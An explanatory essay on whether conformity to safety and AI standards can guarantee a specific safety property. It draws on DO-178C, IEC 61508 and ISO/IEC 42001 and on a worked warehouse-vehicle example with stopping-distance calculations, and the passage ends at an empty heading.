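# Can certification to an AI standard establish a specific safety property?

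## What a certificate says, and what a safety property is

In certification, an independent body checks something against published requirements and states in writing that it meets them. Certification has long been used in product safety. BSI, the British standards body, published a specification for car seat belts in 1960, and from 1966 every new car in the UK needed front belts with an approved certification mark (Davenport, *Symbolic Computation, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, 2025). Lawmakers now want to use certification for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act depends on a well-developed system of AI certification, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). The report, by a working group of academics, auditors and companies, found that many parts of such a system were already in place but that the system as a whole was not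 yet running.

People who rely on a certificate usually care about something narrower than the standard behind it. Someone who works next to a robot wants to know whether that machine will stop before it hits her. The certificate records only that an assessor found certain requirements met. How well that finding supports a claim about the robot's behavior depends on what the requirements were and how the assessor interpreted them.

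### Standards, certifiers and accreditors

The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". An assessor can check a developer against a rule but hardly against a guideline. A rule about an activity ("test the brakes before shipping") also differs from a rule about a result ("the brakes hold on a 5% slope").

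Standards bodies separate rules from guidance by document type. Davenport, who convenes a European working group on AI standards, points out that a technical report from the IEC or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) contains no requirements, while an International Standard may contain clauses with the word "shall". But the Schwartz Reisman Institute working group complained that assessors already use many guidance documents on ethical AI for conformity assessments, even though the documents were never meant for that purpose.

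ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, a process, a design, a claim, a person or an organisation, and the requirements may be "detailed or general". The assessor collects evidence through tests, inspections or audits, reviews whether the evidence is adequate, decides, and issues a statement of conformity. The statement is called a declaration if the product's maker does the assessment and a certificate if an independent third party does. Each statement has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers. The issuer can repeat the checks later and withdraw the statement if the object no longer passes.

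Under the same vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Any legal effect comes from outside the statement. The EU, for example, grants a presumption of conformity to products that follow certain standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this presumption as shifting the burden of evidence without removing the duty to comply.

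ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, according to its page on *conformity assessment*. Separate certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. *Why accredited providers are the right choice* (2022), from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS, describes accreditation as assurance of a certifier's technical competence. An accredited certificate is therefore better evidence that the assessor was competent, but accreditation adds nothing to the requirements the assessor checked.

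### Organisations, products and people

Certifiers follow different rules for each of the three things they commonly certify. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of slides from an accreditation body, lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17024 for people.

Suppose a company builds driverless vehicles for warehouses. The company could hold a certificate for its management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to run its AI work. A vehicle could have a product certificate, and the engineer who calibrates its sensors could hold a personal certificate of competence. Only the product certificate covers the vehicle itself.

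Management-system certificates are "often misunderstood as product certifications", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute report. This confusion matters for AI because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation manages AI. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes that it does not certify the safety of a deployed system. Even a product certificate may not apply to the system in use, because developers release new versions and retrain models, so the system may differ from the one assessed a few months earlier.

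### Four kinds of requirement

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, sort the requirements in a standard into four kinds. One kind covers the development process and another covers the resources used. The other two cover the product's internal attributes, which an inspector can establish by examining the product, and its external attributes, which show when the product is in use.

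IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, sets requirements on both the development process and internal product attributes. Its 2010 edition requires developers to verify that the tools in their toolset are compatible, which is a process requirement. An example for internal attributes is that parts of a program must share memory or devices in a fixed way planned in advance, unless the developer can justify not doing so. For an external attribute, Davenport gives the example of a seat-belt clip that must stay shut under a set force. Resource requirements cover things such as staff effort, tools and budgets. An example would be a rule that every code reviewer must hold a certain qualification.

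The kind of requirement determines what an assessor learns from checking it. To check the seat-belt clip, she pulls on it in a machine, which tests the clip itself. To check that a team verified its tools, she reads records and interviews people, which tells her what the team did. Software standards have mostly set requirements of this second kind. Fenton and Neil found more than 250 standards relevant to software engineering and concluded that such standards "almost entirely neglect the product", whereas traditional engineering standards specify properties the product must have and tests for them. Their survey is nearly thirty years old, so it doesn't cover current AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but anyone can go through a new standard clause by clause and sort its requirements into those about the product and those about the team's work.

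### From certificate to property

To get from "the assessor certified this vehicle" to "this vehicle will stop in time", three things have to hold:

1. The finding is correct. The vehicle did meet the requirements as the assessor read them.
2. The reading is the intended one. The developer and the assessor took the requirements to mean what the drafters meant.
3. The requirements, read that way, entail the property. No system could meet them all and lack the property, given whatever assumptions the inference states.

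If one of these fails, the vehicle may still stop in time, but the certificate is no longer a sufficient reason to think it will.

A finding can be wrong because assessors make mistakes, and there are anecdotes of developers shopping around for a lenient assessor. It can also be impossible to tell whether a finding is right. Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, treated a standard as a set of requirements and found that nobody could objectively assess conformity to most of them. Two competent assessors could then disagree about the same product and have no objective way to settle the disagreement.

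Some requirements state a high-level goal and leave the rest to judgement. For example, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic software require that other software must not interfere with the software that carries out the safety requirements. Two programs can slow each other down by competing for the processor's fast memory, and the text alone doesn't settle whether this counts as interference, because that depends on the system. It must count if the safety requirements set a time limit, but otherwise that reading is too broad.

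Other requirements are vague on purpose. IEC 61508 covers many kinds of machines, so it requires developers to select and justify a set of techniques. To keep software on time, they may run it in a cycle with a guaranteed maximum length, trigger each task by the clock, respond to events within a guaranteed maximum time, or use another method they can justify. This freedom is sensible, but it means that two developers can conform to the same clause with quite different designs. If a certificate gives only the clause number, a reader can't learn from it which design the vehicle has.

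A developer can also meet the letter of a requirement but miss its spirit. IEC 61508 requires source code that people can read, understand and test, and a review of every module. The drafters may well have wanted reviewers to judge readability, but a team whose reviewers look only for logic errors has still reviewed every module. Drafters can close that gap by prescribing the review in detail, including the share of code to sample and the inspectors' qualifications, but this rules out other methods that might have given better evidence.

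Stating a requirement as a number does not remove the problem. Davenport imagines a cancer that 1% of people have and two tests for it. The first always answers "no cancer". The second catches every case but also raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the first test is wrong 100 times and the second 198 times, so the useless test would pass a requirement of "at least 99% accuracy" that the useful one fails. In its request for standards under the AI Act, the European Commission tells drafters to understand accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task and not to confuse it with the statistical measure, but this definition leaves open which measure fits which task.

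Entailment can fail even when the finding and the reading are both correct. Davenport's clip must hold however the force is distributed across its two straps. His test loads each strap and then both equally, so a few pulls stand in for an endless range of possible loads. Engineers can presumably accept this because they know a good deal about how metal behaves between the loads they try, but that knowledge is an assumption the test does not establish. Such assumptions are sometimes false. Davenport's example is the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers had in effect programmed cars to recognise the test. Regulators had relied on the cars behaving on the road as they did in the test.

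### Arguing for conformity and arguing for safety

Because of the entailment step, a good argument that a product conforms to a standard is structured differently from a good argument that it is safe. To argue for conformity, the author takes each requirement in the standard and shows what it means for this product and what evidence there is that the product meets it. To argue for safety, the author starts from the hazards, the ways the product could hurt somebody, and shows how the developers have dealt with each. Developers can write a safety argument, which in its full form is a safety case, even where no standard exists. They can also write a flawless argument for conformity to a standard that does nothing for safety.

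A conformity argument and a safety argument can share material. If a standard requires a design that tolerates the failure of one part, the passage showing that a vehicle has such a design can also help address the hazard of a failed sensor. But a conformity argument can't serve as a safety argument without a further premise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template with two premises, that the system adheres to the developer's safety framework and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. An assessor can check the first, but the second is what links conformity to safety, and it needs its own argument, which a certificate of conformity does not supply.

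### What counts as a safety property

A safety property is a claim about a particular system that can be true or false. A complete claim specifies the system and version, what it does or does not do, the operating conditions (places, users, inputs and uses), the threshold if some failures are allowed, and the level of confidence. Threshold and confidence are easy to confuse. If a claimant is 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one miss in 10,000, the threshold is the limit on misses. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, so new test results can change it even if the system stays the same.

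Much of the language around AI assurance does not specify these parts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls for independent firms to verify the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Until someone specifies what a system is trusted to do, for whom, and how often it may fail, no test result could show the claim to be false. The word "responsible" has the same problem. The Schwartz Reisman Institute working group found that early drafts of AI management standards deliberately left its core meaning open because they dealt with how an organisation makes and carries out decisions. The group asked what such a system is meant to achieve, such as safety, efficiency or profit, and thought governments should answer because standards committees lack the standing to do so.

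More technical words can fail in the same way. Davenport quotes a 2021 ISO/IEC report that defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No machine literally meets that definition, since some circumstances will always defeat it. If a claimant specifies the circumstances, an assessor can test the claim.

### The warehouse vehicle

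The invented company's vehicle carries pallets along aisles where people also work. It has two systems for detecting them. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits. A camera feeds a learned detector, a program trained on images to recognise people. The detector is there for people the scanner cannot see, such as someone whose legs are behind a low stack of boxes but whose head and shoulders are in the camera's view. Two claims about this vehicle will serve as test cases.

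Property A: the vehicle stops before touching a stationary person whom the scanner detects at 1.5 m.

Property B: the camera detector misses a person whom the scanner cannot see in fewer than 1 of 10,000 encounters.

| Part of the claim | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The vehicle, in one named version of hardware and software | The camera detector, in one named trained version, as mounted on the vehicle |
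| Behaviour | Stops before touching the person | Detects the person |
| Operating conditions | The person stands still and the scanner detects them at 1.5 m | The scanner cannot see the person |
| Threshold | No contact | Fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 encounters |
| Confidence | Still to be set | Still to be set |

Both claims are incomplete. Property A needs a top speed, a maximum load and a type of floor, and Property B needs a description of which encounters count. The same detector may miss people at quite different rates in a bright hall where everyone wears an orange vest and on a night shift where everyone wears dark overalls, so the company has to say which warehouse conditions the figure applies to before anyone can check it.

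## The view that conformity cannot guarantee safety

Even if an assessor reads every requirement as the drafters meant it and correctly finds that a vehicle meets them all, this establishes a safety property only if the requirements entail it. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, hold that standards for safety-critical software never entail such a property. They write that it is "impossible for conformance to a standard to entail a behavior or safety ..." unless the claim is trivially true. For example, "The vehicle either stops or does not stop" follows from any standard, but only because it is true whether or not the vehicle conforms to one.

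The two researchers, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, make this claim in one sentence and do not argue for it at length. Their paper reports on a 2014 workshop about how to find out whether software safety standards work, and they warn that it includes ideas they do not necessarily endorse. Most of the support for the claim comes from the rest of the paper and from their long study of one aviation standard, DO-178C.

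### The test by counterexample

An inference from requirements to a property fails if a system could meet every requirement and still lack the property. The system must be possible under the inference's stated assumptions, but it does not have to exist or be likely.

Property B is the claim that the warehouse vehicle's camera detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people whom the scanner cannot see. It can be false even when the company has met the requirement "training data shall be reviewed". Suppose the company collects 200,000 images, and three employees look at every image, correct the wrong labels and sign a record. This meets the requirement. But the photographer worked the day shift, where everyone wears an orange vest, and the reviewers were looking for wrong labels, not for missing kinds of clothing. The trained detector relies on the orange, so on the night shift, where everyone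 wears dark overalls, it misses one in fifty people hidden from the scanner.

The drafters could respond by requiring images of every kind of clothing and lighting in the warehouse. Someone can then describe a team that has all the right images but stops training too early. If the drafters add a requirement on training, the next counterexample is a vehicle whose camera sits lower than the camera that took the images. Each added requirement rules out one way of failing, but none of them limits how often the detector misses people. The drafters can end the series by requiring a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, but that is a requirement on the product.

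The NASA claim, as worded, is too strong, because a standard could require the vehicle to stop before touching a stationary person whom the scanner detects at 1.5 m. Any vehicle that meets this requirement has Property A, which is far from trivially true. The difficulty is that the assessor has to judge whether the vehicle would also stop with loads and on floors that she has not tried. Advocates of rationalized standards, which state the property they are meant to achieve, build on the possibility of requiring a property directly.

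Graydon and Holloway relay a proposal from a workshop participant, Wiels, about when conformity would imply correctness. Wiels compared certification to checking a simplified model of a program instead of the program itself. The comparison holds only if the model covers every behaviour the real program can show, an assessor can carry out the check in practice, and each nonconformity corresponds to a real error. A signed record that three people looked at some images does not model the detector's behaviour, so the comparison does not hold for it.

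A counterexample shows only that conformity to a standard does not guarantee the safety property. Reviews of training data, for example, may still prevent many bad detectors. Failing to think of a counterexample does not establish a guarantee either, because people may not have tried hard enough to find one.

### Why software standards leave room for counterexamples

Most requirements in software safety standards specify activities developers must carry out or qualities a document must have. Fenton and Neil criticized this in 1998, and Graydon and Holloway find the same in DO-178C, which regulators accept as a way to show that aircraft software meets airworthiness rules. None of its requirements directly measures the software's contribution to aircraft safety, or even its correctness. An assessor checks, for example, that developers reviewed the software requirements and that their tests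 exercised the code to a specified extent.

Correct software, meaning software that does what its specification requires, can also be unsafe. Suppose the specification for the warehouse vehicle requires it to brake when the scanner detects someone at 1.2 m, but a fully loaded vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop. The loaded vehicle will hit the person even though the software brakes as specified. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that defects in requirements are a bigger problem than defects in code. One of their examples is a car radio that turns itself up at speed. The radio needs a data link to the engine controller, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes or the lights, even if the radio's software contains no errors. Another example is electronic stability control. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, applies to the design of such a system if the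 manufacturer fits one, but the decision whether to fit one may matter more for safety.

Like IEC 61508, DO-178C gives developers some freedom of method, explicitly permitting alternatives if the certifier agrees. One conforming team might write its code in the programming language SPARK, using a method that aims to make the code correct by construction, while another might rely mainly on reviews and tests. Graydon and Holloway call each approach a recipe, and suspect that a standard's efficacy depends on which recipe the developers use. For conformity to guarantee a property, every permitted recipe would have to produce it, including the weakest one an assessor would accept.

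### The unstated argument in DO-178C

DO-178C is meant, according to its stated purpose, to help developers produce software that performs its function, with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy the airworthiness rules. The text contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives would achieve this. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing argument for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as correctness or security. They used the standard's own words where they could, did not guess at reasons missing from the text, and completed the argument before evaluating it.

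DO-178C sorts software by the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, down to Level E, which has no objectives. For Level D, one branch of the argument runs as follows:

1. The top claim is that the software does what it is meant to do and is safe enough for Level D.
2. One of its two premises is that the high-level requirements, which the software team writes, are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements that the team received. A refinement is a more detailed version that keeps what the original demanded. (The other premise is that the finished code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.)
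3. Under the premise about requirements stand three more: the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, they are accurate and consistent, and the team can trace them to the system requirements.
4. The evidence for all three is Data Item 11.14, Software Verification Results, a document that the developers produce.

Two links in this branch are weak. DO-178C does not define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that an agreed definition exists elsewhere. Neither the standard nor its companion volume of supporting information explains why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough. The only reason Holloway and Graydon could write down was that showing these four things is sufficient for Level D. At Level C, developers must also show that the requirements are verifiable and conform to the team's own standards, and that the algorithms are accurate.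 Again, the text does not explain why this is the right list.

In the first of their six observations, Holloway and Graydon note that the premises at the top of the branch are about correctness, while the conclusion is partly about safety. The step from correctness to safety works only because there is a separate safety process outside DO-178C. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes this process as an aircraft-level analysis that must consider what happens if a computer function stops, malfunctions or does something unintended. The people who run the safety process also set the software's level, and the software developers must send them any requirements they add. If the system requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough.

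Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, says the same of the previous edition: "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety". Safety analysts look for hazards in a description of the system, and the standard exists to make the software match that description exactly, so that the software introduces no new hazards. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, found that readers can only infer this assumption from the text, and Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of DO-178C seem totally unaware of it.

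Certification does not catch a mistake made in the safety process. Holloway counted 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. If the analysts assign Level D to software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, the developers will work to 26 objectives instead of the 71 it needs, and an assessor can truthfully certify that they met all 26.

Second, DO-178C also takes the system requirements as given. Those requirements may fail to address a known hazardous state, or even require the system to enter one, and a team that follows DO-178C may then implement the bad requirements correctly. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work poorly in fields where software developers write their own requirements. The warehouse company is in this position if its programmers choose the 1.2 m braking distance themselves.

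They also observe that the argument ultimately rests entirely on documents and assumes that each one is complete, unambiguous and consistent, among other things. Yet no objective directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. The reasons behind the objectives are hard to recover, because the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed little on why. The strength of the supporting arguments depends on the details of each project. Finally, they say that an alternative to DO-178C built on explicit assurance cases looks feasible, and that the FAA had already begun work on one.

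Holloway and Graydon found that nobody can judge the supporting arguments in the abstract, because the judgment depends on what a particular team's documents contain. They consider the FAA wise to approve software only for specific products. This dependence on project details is the strongest reason to doubt that the standard's objectives entail the top claim. If they did, a reader could confirm it from the text of the standard.

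Given DO-178C's assumptions, they thought its main arguments generally adequate to an appropriate degree of confidence. If someone else guarantees complete system requirements, correct software is necessarily safe, but conformity to the standard still does not entail that the software is correct. In a preliminary sort of the 71 Level A objectives, Holloway expected only 21 to belong to the argument that the software is correct, 36 to support confidence in that argument, and 14 to supply context. One of the 36 is that the tests run every statement in the program. A program can be correct even if the tests skipped some lines, but people have better grounds to trust it if the tests ran them all. In the finished study, every difference between Level B and Level A concerned confidence in this way. An assessor who certifies to Level A rather than Level B therefore knows more about how carefully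 the team checked its work, but has not established any further property of the program.

### What it means for a standard to work

Standards might still be useful even if conformity does not entail safety. Graydon and Holloway distinguish four things people could mean when they say that a standard works.

In the most ambitious sense, a standard works if developers who follow it reduce the uncertainty about a safety claim and keep it within a limit. This sense is the most directly relevant to deciding whether to put a system into use, but Graydon and Holloway think that too little is known to say whether any standard works in this sense. In a more modest sense, a standard works if developers who follow it make fewer mistakes of certain known kinds, or catch more of them.

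The other two meanings are about people. A standard may promote competence, because developers learn from it or because the effort of conforming keeps incompetent firms out. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. A standard may also give certifiers leverage. An assessor who thinks a design is dangerous can withhold the certificate until the developer changes it, even if the standard's text is ambiguous. If a standard works in only these two ways, its value lies in the team's skill or the assessor's judgement, and a buyer who knows only that the vehicle conforms knows little about how it brakes.

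The filter model explains how a standard might reduce uncertainty about one product. In *Systematic Analysis of Critical Systems Certification*, Steele treats certification as a safety-critical system in which an accident means certifying a system that the certifier should have rejected. Each requirement is a filter that catches some faults, and the next filter may catch a fault that the previous one missed. This lets a certifier apply ordinary hazard analysis to certification itself. Steele did this with one certification scheme and then used the scheme in a hypothetical certification of a diabetes information system.

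Suppose a design review catches a certain kind of fault 60% of the time, testing catches it 70% of the time and an outside audit 50% of the time. If the three succeed or fail independently, the fault gets past all of them with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. But if the reviewers, testers and auditors all work from the same list of clothing, and nobody put dark overalls on it, they will tend to miss the same faults. The chance that the fault gets past all three could then be as high as 30%, the miss rate of testing alone.

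Nobody can do this calculation for a real standard with any confidence. Graydon and Holloway note that there is rarely definitive evidence that a technique required by standards works, and that a technique may work well only in combination with others. The model also cannot show that conformity entails safety, because any filter that can miss a fault could let an unsafe system conform.

### From a process to a failure rate

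Some standards include numerical safety targets, which can make conformity look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate the risk if a safety function fails, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of tolerable failure probabilities. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reproduces the ranges below from the 1998 edition.

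| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in continuous use) | Failures per demand (functions that act only when needed) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

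If each encounter with a hidden person counts as one demand, Property B's limit of 1 miss in 10,000 is at the boundary of SIL 4, the strictest level.

Engineers can often check before release whether hardware meets a target failure rate, because operating experience and industry databases show how often parts randomly corrode and wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, not wear, and testing before release can rarely demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Standards such as IEC 61508 therefore require a more rigorous development process for software at higher safety integrity levels, instead of a demonstrated failure rate.

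Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between such a process and the failure rate. Good tools and methods do not necessarily produce software that fails as rarely as required. They quote Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes for each SIL reflect value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim to have met that level. They also quote McDermid, who concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels yield lower failure rates, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. DO-178B explicitly states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate.

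The problem is partly that people confuse two kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes how often the software will fail, while evidence about the process affects how confident people can be in their beliefs about the software. If a systems engineer asks whether the braking software meets its target and is told that the team followed the process for SIL 3, the question hasn't been answered. Habli and colleagues think that such an answer may comfort regulators but has little relevance to the safety of the overall system.

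On this view, process evidence can still help show that other evidence deserves trust. A test report on a vehicle's brakes is more trustworthy if the testers were independent of the designers and every safety requirement had a test. But someone still has to argue from the test results that the vehicle itself is safe.

### Why the scheme transfers badly to machine learning

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, asked whether safety integrity levels (SILs) could be extended to learned systems. The paper was part of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Functional safety standards have tables of measures for each step of software development, and the SIL determines which combinations a developer may choose. These tables are designed for programs written by people. Standards committees could draw up new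 tables for machine learning, with their own development steps and measures, but Adler and Klaes see two obstacles.

A new measure for learned systems ought to be as effective as the existing measures are for hand-written programs at the same SIL. But the standards never state how effective the existing measures are, so a committee trying to match them would have no figure to aim for. The failure probabilities attached to each SIL apply only to random hardware faults, and the standards class every software fault as systematic.

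If the hardware figures were applied anyway, learned systems would usually fall short. At SIL 4, the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The best of these rates is at least ten times the limit. The figures are from 2022 and do not come from systems that detect people in warehouses, so a particular detector today may do much better. The target also applies to the whole safety function, and a second, different sensor could provide part of the required reliability. Better models would reduce this shortfall but would not supply the missing baseline.

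Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe a related problem in aviation in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, using the example of a program that finds the runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and light, so developers use millions of images in place of a full specification. The software standard also requires them to trace each line of code to a requirement, but a trained network is a large mathematical expression full of learned numbers, and no one can say which requirement a given number implements. The argument that Holloway and Graydon rebuilt depends on requirements that developers can write down and code that faithfully implements them. Vidot and colleagues think developers can supply neither in the usual way for a learned runway detector.

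### The reply that process requirements remove known causes of failure

Defenders of process requirements can answer that these rules come from experience. If a team tests one version of a program and ships another, its test results do not apply to the version in use. Requiring the team to track its versions removes that cause of failure, whatever the program does. Similarly, once somebody has traced a vehicle's failure to detect a worker to a set of images full of orange vests, a rule about the clothing shown in such images will protect people around the next vehicle.

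The record in aviation gives this reply some support. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, points out that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure, and thinks that the standard "appears to work extremely well". He also admits that no one knows why. Developers therefore cannot tell which practices matter, and might drop one that does.

Graydon and Holloway accept that rules based on past mistakes make a new system safer to the extent that it resembles old ones. But a standard may cover every known cause of failure and still not work, because its rules are too weak or an important cause is still unknown. Rules can also go out of date. A ban on most backward jumps in a program may have prevented errors when people wrote in assembly language, but engineers cannot apply it to most modern programming languages. Machine learning is a much larger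 change, and some of the ways a learned detector fails will not be on any list engineers drew up for hand-written code.

Someone who defends process requirements in this way now claims only that conformity makes a high miss rate less likely, not that it guarantees Property B. To learn whether this detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, she would still have to examine the detector.

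## The view that a standard can be written to guarantee a property

Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C because the text contains so little of it. Drafters could instead decide first which property every conforming product should have, then write requirements that produce it and record why those requirements do so. Knight (2014) proposed much of this in *Safety Standards*. He wanted a technical structure for standards based on the desired properties of conforming products, a drafting process that protects technical quality, and a funding model that lets people read standards for free.

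Knight (2012) had already criticized existing standards two years earlier in *A Standard for Standards*, a set of slides from the University of Virginia. He complained that the people who will have to follow a standard tend to write it, that the wording is often unclear, and that most standards don't define what it means to conform. One of his examples is a passage on software from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. The passage lists "design requirements to consider", including redundancy, fault detection and "best and common practices". A team can consider redundancy and decide against it, leaving the product unchanged.

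His remedies included a review by independent experts named in the standard and a trial in a "laboratory" before publication. A trial could show whether teams that follow the requirements achieve the property, which matters most where nobody can derive the property from the requirements.

### Goal, guidance and rationale

Knight and a co-author later described what they called a rationalized standard, which has three parts. The goal defines the property a conforming product should have, the guidance sets out what developers should do to achieve it, and the rationale explains why following the guidance should achieve the goal. They used ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, as their worked example, and argued that a standard without a written rationale is needlessly hard to use, maintain and revise.

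A rationalized standard for the warehouse vehicle might have Property A as its goal, meaning that the vehicle stops before touching a stationary person whom the scanner detects at 1.5 m. The guidance could set limits on speed, reaction time and braking, and the rationale could be a calculation showing that any vehicle within those limits stops in less than 1.5 m. If a customer wanted to use the vehicle on a ramp, an engineer could find the line in the calculation that assumes a level floor.

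The two proposers promised reasonable confidence, not proof, that a conforming product has the property, so a standard's rationale can still be weak. For example, a committee could write a rationalized standard for the camera detector in which the guidance is a thorough review of the training images and the rationale is that detectors learn from images. The standard would contain all three parts, but a conforming detector could still miss one person in fifty. A critic would at least see where the reasoning is weak without first reconstructing it.

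Some researchers have tried to put a number on confidence of this kind. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to validate a theory that starts from confidence that a program has no faults, which standards help to supply, and ends with a conservative prediction of operation without failure. The arithmetic behind such a prediction is short. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the braking program has no faults. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs, so:

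P(no failure) = 0.95 + 0.05 × P(no failure, given a fault) ≥ 0.95

The result is a probability that depends on someone justifying the 95%. The approach also suits hand-written programs better than learned ones, because developers can hope that a braking program has no faults, but hardly anyone expects a camera detector never to miss.

### The strict condition

A guarantee requires more than reasonable confidence. Write R1 to Rn for the requirements of a standard, W for the assumptions about the world, and P for the property. The requirements entail the property under those assumptions if no possible situation makes W and all of R1 to Rn true and P false. In symbols:

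W, R1, …, Rn ⊨ P

Drafters can satisfy this condition trivially in two ways. If two requirements contradict each other, no product can conform, so no conforming product lacks the property. And if the assumptions already include the property ("assume that the vehicle never hits anyone"), it follows whatever the requirements are. A useful entailment therefore needs requirements that at least one real product can meet, and assumptions that people can check separately from the property.

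Requirements engineers, who study how to state what a system is for, arrived at the same condition in the 1990s. *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, a 1997 paper by Zave and Michael Jackson, distinguishes three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's course notes, *Terminology*, restate. A requirement states what the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain knowledge describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification also states something wanted, but engineers can implement it directly, and it helps to satisfy the requirement. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that a specification has to give the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about its environment.

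A safety property here is close to what Zave and Jackson call a requirement. A standard's limits on a product correspond to their specification, and W corresponds to their domain knowledge. By their definition, engineers have finished the job if the specification and the domain knowledge together entail the requirement.

Their distinction explains why a standard for machines usually needs W. If someone spills water in an aisle and the vehicle has no sensor for water, the spill is what Zave and Jackson call an unshared action, one in which the machine takes no part. An engineer therefore cannot make the vehicle brake earlier in response to the spill. The drafters have to assume dry floors, require a water sensor, or set limits strict enough for wet floors.

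### Deriving Property A

Suppose a standard sets three requirements for warehouse vehicles. A vehicle's top speed must be at most 2 m/s. It must start braking within 0.2 s after the scanner detects a person. When braking on the test floor with any permitted load, it must decelerate at 2 m/s² or more.

The vehicle covers some distance before the brakes act and some more while they act. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the total is:

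d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At the three limits, the vehicle travels 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m before it brakes and 4 / 4 = 1.0 m while braking, so it stops after 1.4 m. A slower vehicle, a quicker reaction or a stronger brake makes d smaller. A vehicle at the limits therefore has the longest stopping distance of any that conforms, and it stops 10 cm short of a person at 1.5 m. The formula covers every possible vehicle, so nobody has to search for counterexamples.

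The derivation assumes that the warehouse floor is level and grips at least as well as the test floor, that the scanner's distance reading is accurate to within 10 cm, and that the brakes are no more worn than on the day of the test. If any of these assumptions is false, a vehicle can meet all three requirements and still lack Property A.

| Floor | Deceleration | Distance to stop | Stops within 1.5 m? |
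|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and level, as in the test | 2 m/s² | 1.4 m | Yes |
| Dry, sloping down by 5% | About 1.5 m/s² | About 1.7 m | No |
| Wet and level | 1 m/s² | 2.4 m | No |

Drafters who know about wet floors can set tighter limits instead of assuming the floor is dry. If the top speed is 1.5 m/s, a vehicle that brakes at only 1 m/s² on a wet floor travels 0.3 m before braking and about 1.1 m while braking, so it still stops within 1.5 m. Property A then follows from weaker assumptions, but the vehicle is slower.

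The vehicle takes 1.2 s to stop from 2 m/s (0.2 s to react and 1 s to brake), and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 m. If the scanner detects her at 1.5 m, they collide after about 0.4 s, with the vehicle still moving at about 1.5 m/s. To stop before reaching her, the vehicle would have to detect her at 1.4 + 1.92 = 3.32 m. Property A remains true because it covers only people who stand still. Its derivation is sound, but it is too narrow for a warehouse where people walk.

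### Limits that a tester can measure

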